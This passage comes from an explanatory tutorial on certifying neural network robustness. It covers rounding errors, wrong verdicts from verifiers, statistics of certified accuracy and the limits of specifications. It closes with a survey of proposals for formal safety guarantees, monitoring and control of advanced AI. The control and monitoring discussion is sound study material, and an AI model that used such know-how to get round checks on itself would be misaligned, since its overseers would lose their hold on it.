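The last column uses a double-precision run of the network to replace some worst-case assumptions with measured values. In 16-bit half precision, the certifier certified nothing for any network. This is a serious limitation because large models often run in 16-bit formats.

Some trust is still necessary. A proof assistant checked the theory, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python, and the theory assumes a standard form of rounding that some software does not follow.

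### Wrong verdicts from verifiers

Ordinary programming errors can also produce false certificates. In the 2023 verification competition, the tool Marabou reported proofs for every case in a benchmark of vision transformers. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the result was later found to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. No other tool had found a counterexample there, so comparing the tools' answers could not expose the error.

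Zhou and colleagues built a test for such errors. They trained 26 networks to misclassify 206 chosen inputs but resist attacks elsewhere, so that the usual search for counterexamples would miss these planted inputs. Any tool that certifies a box containing a planted input is wrong. The test exposed bugs in Marabou and in two of the strongest tools in the competition, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

The competition has recorded wrong verdicts too. For 2025, Kaulen and colleagues count them in two ways, both of which include claims of a violation without a valid counterexample. Under the first, a counterexample is valid only if it strictly violates the specification when the organisers run it. The second allows a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

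| Tool | Strict | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |

The organisers considered allowing a tolerance when checking counterexamples because some worked on one machine and failed on another. With a tolerance, more counterexamples are accepted and contradict more proofs, so each tool gains as many wrong verdicts as it loses accepted proofs. Many of the rejected proofs could still be correct, because an input that violates only the relaxed specification does not refute the original one.

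Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for counterexamples in 2026. The input must now lie exactly within the permitted set, and the organisers compute the output in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the specification only when a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is allowed, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample does not count against another tool's proof. The organisers acknowledge that very close cases still depend on the reference software they chose.

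A clean record in the competition is useful evidence, but the tool may still have bugs, because the competition penalizes a wrong proof only if somebody has a counterexample. One benchmark reduces this problem by building networks from 3-SAT puzzles with known answers, 50 with a solution and 50 without.

### Making the proof cover the program

The simplest remedy is directed rounding, in which the verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the interval always contains the exact result. This protects against the verifier's rounding. The analysis must also allow for how the deployed software performs its sums if it is to cover the network's rounding. Jia and Rinard suggest stating which implementations a tool's results apply to.

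Another option is to restrict the network's weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are coarse enough, the program can remove any error by rounding to the nearest permitted value, so the verifier and the program compute exactly the same function. The restricted network may be harder to train.

Proof checking protects against bugs in the verifier's search by having it write out its proof for a small separate program to check. For the two-input network from the earlier sections at an epsilon of 0.4, the proof could consist of the split on the sign of x₁ − x₂ and a lower limit for each half, 2x₁ ≥ 1.2 and 2x₂ ≥ 0.2. Finding the right splits in a large network can take hours, but checking each step takes only simple arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing proof-producing methods work only with particular verifiers. Kaulen and colleagues list mandatory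 proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

A checker does not help if it misrepresents the network in the same way as the verifier, for example by ignoring rounding. The false certificates Murray found came from a program whose proof was correct but relied on a false assumption.

A bug in the verifier is probably a greater risk than rounding if the network's owner trained it in the ordinary way and runs it in single precision. A proof that assumes real arithmetic should be treated as weak evidence of robustness if the network comes from an untrusted source or runs in 16-bit precision.

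### What the percentage counts

Certified accuracy describes the inputs that someone tested. The figure of 74.2% comes from 1,000 randomly chosen reviews, and a different 1,000 would have given a slightly different result. For a share p measured on n random inputs, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.742 and n = 1,000, the margin of error is 2.7 percentage points, so the share for all reviews of the same kind is probably between 71.5% and 76.9%. For 10,000 test images, the margin is at most about one point.

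A small sample is weak evidence of the share of inputs a verifier can certify. For example, a verifier could not certify any of the first ten test images for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network mentioned in an earlier section. Even if those ten were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a certified share of up to about 26%.

When two networks are tested on the same images, some of the sampling error cancels, because the same difficult images count against both. The comparison then depends on the images certified for only one network. A gap of half a percentage point on 10,000 images would be strong evidence of a real difference if it came from 50 such images that all favoured one network, but almost no evidence if it came from 1,000 that split 525 to 475.

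The margin of error is also valid only if future inputs resemble the test inputs. A margin calculated from film reviews does not apply to restaurant reviews, or to film reviews written in a different style.

#### Stable predictions can be wrong

A deployed system can compute a new certificate for each input it receives, but it does not know the correct class. The certificate can therefore only show that every input in the perturbation set gets the same prediction. Murray reports how often his networks' predictions are certifiably stable and how often they are also correct. These figures assume real arithmetic:

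| Data | Clean accuracy | Certified stable | Certified stable and correct | Errors among certified predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.40% | 95.74% | 95.40% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.74% | 46.12% | 35.95% | 22% |
| HIGGS | 71.91% | 82.88% | 62.69% | 24% |

On HIGGS, a physics task with two classes, the network is wrong on 28% of all inputs and 24% of those with a certificate, so in this case a certificate is only weak evidence that the prediction is right.

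Certificates at run time are still useful against attacks. If an attacker has changed an image by at most epsilon before the system receives it, the original image lies in the box around the altered one. A certificate for that box therefore shows that the attack did not change the prediction.

An attacker may alter the image so that it cannot be certified, and the system then needs another way to handle it, such as human review. Even a complete verifier is sure to certify every altered version only if the prediction is stable within twice epsilon of the original.

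#### A figure near zero

A very low certified accuracy, like a single undecided case, may reflect loose bounds and not a fragile network. Murray compared his certifier with GPUPoly, an older tool that uses linear bounds. On the same Fashion MNIST network, GPUPoly's single-precision version had a certified accuracy of 0.02%, compared with 78.47% for Murray's basic method. GPUPoly had the easier task, because its box of permitted changes lay inside Murray's ball.

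Most of the gap comes from GPUPoly's cautious treatment of rounding. GPUPoly reached 49.43% without it. Murray also had an advantage because the training method was designed for Lipschitz bounds. A reader who saw only the lower figure could easily conclude that small changes fool the network on nearly every image.

When a verifier fails to certify an image, a successful attack shows that the network is not robust there. For Murray's CIFAR-10 network, real-arithmetic certificates cover 46.1% of the test images, and attacks show that at least 33.4% are not robust. The remaining 20.5% are undecided.

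### Whether the specification captures what matters

Even a correct proof covers only the inputs in its perturbation set. For images, a limit on how much each pixel can change excludes many ordinary changes. Shifting a picture by one pixel changes the pixels along a sharp edge between black and white by the full range, so a box with an epsilon of 0.1 does not contain the shifted picture. The same applies to most rotations. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by a large amount, and fog, darkness or a new camera changes nearly every pixel.

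Researchers can write specifications for some of these cases. One benchmark in the 2025 competition concerns a camera that moves forwards or turns slightly inside a room. Kaulen and colleagues give example limits of 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees. The benchmark converts each movement into a separate range for every pixel, so the resulting box also contains many images that no camera movement could produce. The movements are far smaller than a robot would make, so the proofs establish little about a robot in use.

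On text, a proof can require the prediction to stay the same when it should change. If the list of synonyms for "funny" includes "strange", then "a funny film" and "a strange film" must get the same label, although the first is clearly praise and the second may not be. A network could get that certificate by failing to distinguish words that it should. The list also omits most ways of saying the same thing, so a certificate for every listed substitution in "a funny film" does not cover "it made me laugh".

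La Malfa and Kwiatkowska criticise most work on text robustness for using a narrow definition that only requires a prediction to survive minor changes to the text. They argue for testing whether a classifier handles linguistic phenomena correctly even when the wording differs considerably. They say few researchers do this because suitable test sentences are hard to generate automatically. Many accurate classifiers fail on such phenomena even when choosing between only two classes, and a certificate against synonym swaps would not reveal that weakness.

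The competition's benchmark of sentence classifiers comes closer to testing robustness to changes that preserve meaning, because it uses the boxes around reworded sentences described earlier, and a language model generated some of the rewordings. But the proof covers only a network with one hidden layer of 128 units, not the much larger pretrained model that turns each sentence into that network's input vector.

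#### Is 100% possible?

A specification can also be impossible to satisfy. If the boxes around a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog overlap, no classifier can be correct throughout both. At an epsilon of 0.5, every image's box contains the same uniform grey picture, so a classifier can be certified correct on images from only one class.

The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier. It is above zero when the same input can belong to more than one class, as with a blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog. Requiring the classifier to give the same answer for every input in a box raises this minimum error.

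Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, calculate that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49%, compared with a best result of 62.84% in 2023. These figures must refer to a small epsilon, probably 2/255, since the best method in the earlier table certifies only about 40% at 8/255. If the limit is right, certified accuracy at that small epsilon has little room to improve.

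The limit depends on assumptions about how the images of each class are distributed and where the classes meet. Nobody knows the distribution of photographs, so anyone calculating the limit has to estimate that distribution from a sample. The test images alone would probably give a much higher limit. At 2/255, an error is unavoidable only if two images with different labels differ by no more than about four grey levels at every pixel, and photographs of different objects are rarely that similar.

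A stronger verifier could test the 67.49% limit. One CIFAR-10 network in the 2026 competition had certificates for 66.04% of the test images at this epsilon, with another 6.58% undecided. If more than about a quarter of the undecided images turned out to be robust, the network would exceed the limit. It would have to do so by about one percentage point before sampling error became an unlikely explanation.

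*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) examines a weaker requirement that allows the prediction to change for a small share of the inputs in the neighbourhood. Accuracy still has a limit, but it corresponds to the limit for strict robustness over a much smaller neighbourhood. Accepting rare failures could therefore permit higher accuracy.

### Proofs for advanced AI

Some researchers hope to extend formal guarantees to much more capable AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. In a robustness certificate, the perturbation set serves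 as the world model, and the requirement that the margins be positive serves as the safety specification.

Supporters of formal verification argue that tests can only sample a system's behaviour, which is a poor basis for trust if one rare failure could be catastrophic. They also expect AI to make proofs easier to obtain. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) points out that a proof can be hard to find but easy to check, so people could use a proof written by an AI system they do not trust. The proof could also cover only a program or controller that the AI system designed, which may be small enough to verify.

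A small version of this idea already exists in one benchmark from the 2025 competition. It consists of nine control tasks in which the verified network includes the equations of motion. The verification tool must prove, for every state within given bounds, that the safety constraints hold and that the controlled system stays within the safe region. These tasks have two to six state variables, and their equations can be written down.

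Critics doubt that formal verification will work for the most serious dangers. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof establishes facts about a model, not about the physical world. For example, a guarantee against AI-assisted biological attacks would seem to need a detailed model of human biology, which nobody has. It would also need accurate data about the current state of the world.

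The work on rounding gives both sides some support. Although computer arithmetic is much better understood than human biology, a small mismatch between the model and the machine still produced false certificates. But when Murray added rounding to the model, most of his networks kept nearly all of their certified accuracy.

Formal checks of language models are still very limited. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) build a tree of the texts a model may generate from one prompt and calculate the probability of a property, such as biased wording. To keep the tree manageable, they follow only the most likely tokens at each step, for example the top three, and stop after a fixed length. If the top three tokens have 90% of the probability at every step, a 20-token answer gives about 3.5 billion texts, which together have only about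 12% of the probability. The calculation is exact for the texts in the tree but does not cover other continuations or any other prompt.

Some supporters of the framework have since emphasized weaker guarantees more. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose an AI system without goals of its own that would estimate the probability of harm from another system's planned action, so that risky actions could be blocked. In January 2026, Dalrymple told *The Guardian* that the science needed to make advanced systems reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure. He thought the next best option was to control and limit the harm.

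Much of the disagreement is about which parts of the world people can model accurately. Guarantees look most realistic for systems with well-understood physics, such as power grids and aircraft controls. Nobody yet has a specification of harm that a verifier could use for a general-purpose assistant, and making verifiers faster would not solve that problem.

### A checklist for reading a certificate

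- **The network:** Does the deployed system use the same weights, number format and software as the verified one? Further training or a switch to 16 bits requires a new proof.
- **The source of the weights:** If an untrusted party supplied them, does the verifier account for rounding when the network runs?
- **The verifier:** Has anyone checked its proofs independently or tested it on planted counterexamples?
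- **The permitted changes:** Look at several inputs from the perturbation set, including extreme ones. Should they all get the same label? Which likely changes are missing?
- **The type of figure:** Does the percentage count predictions that are both stable and correct, or only stable ones?
- **The sample:** How many inputs were tested, and did someone choose them at random? Do they resemble the inputs the system will receive?
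- **The undecided cases:** How far is the certified accuracy below the accuracy under a strong attack on the same inputs?
- **The type of guarantee:** Is it a proof or a statistical guarantee from random sampling? If it is statistical, what is the confidence level, and does the deployed system use the same vote?
- **Uncertified inputs:** What will the system do when it receives an input that it cannot certify?
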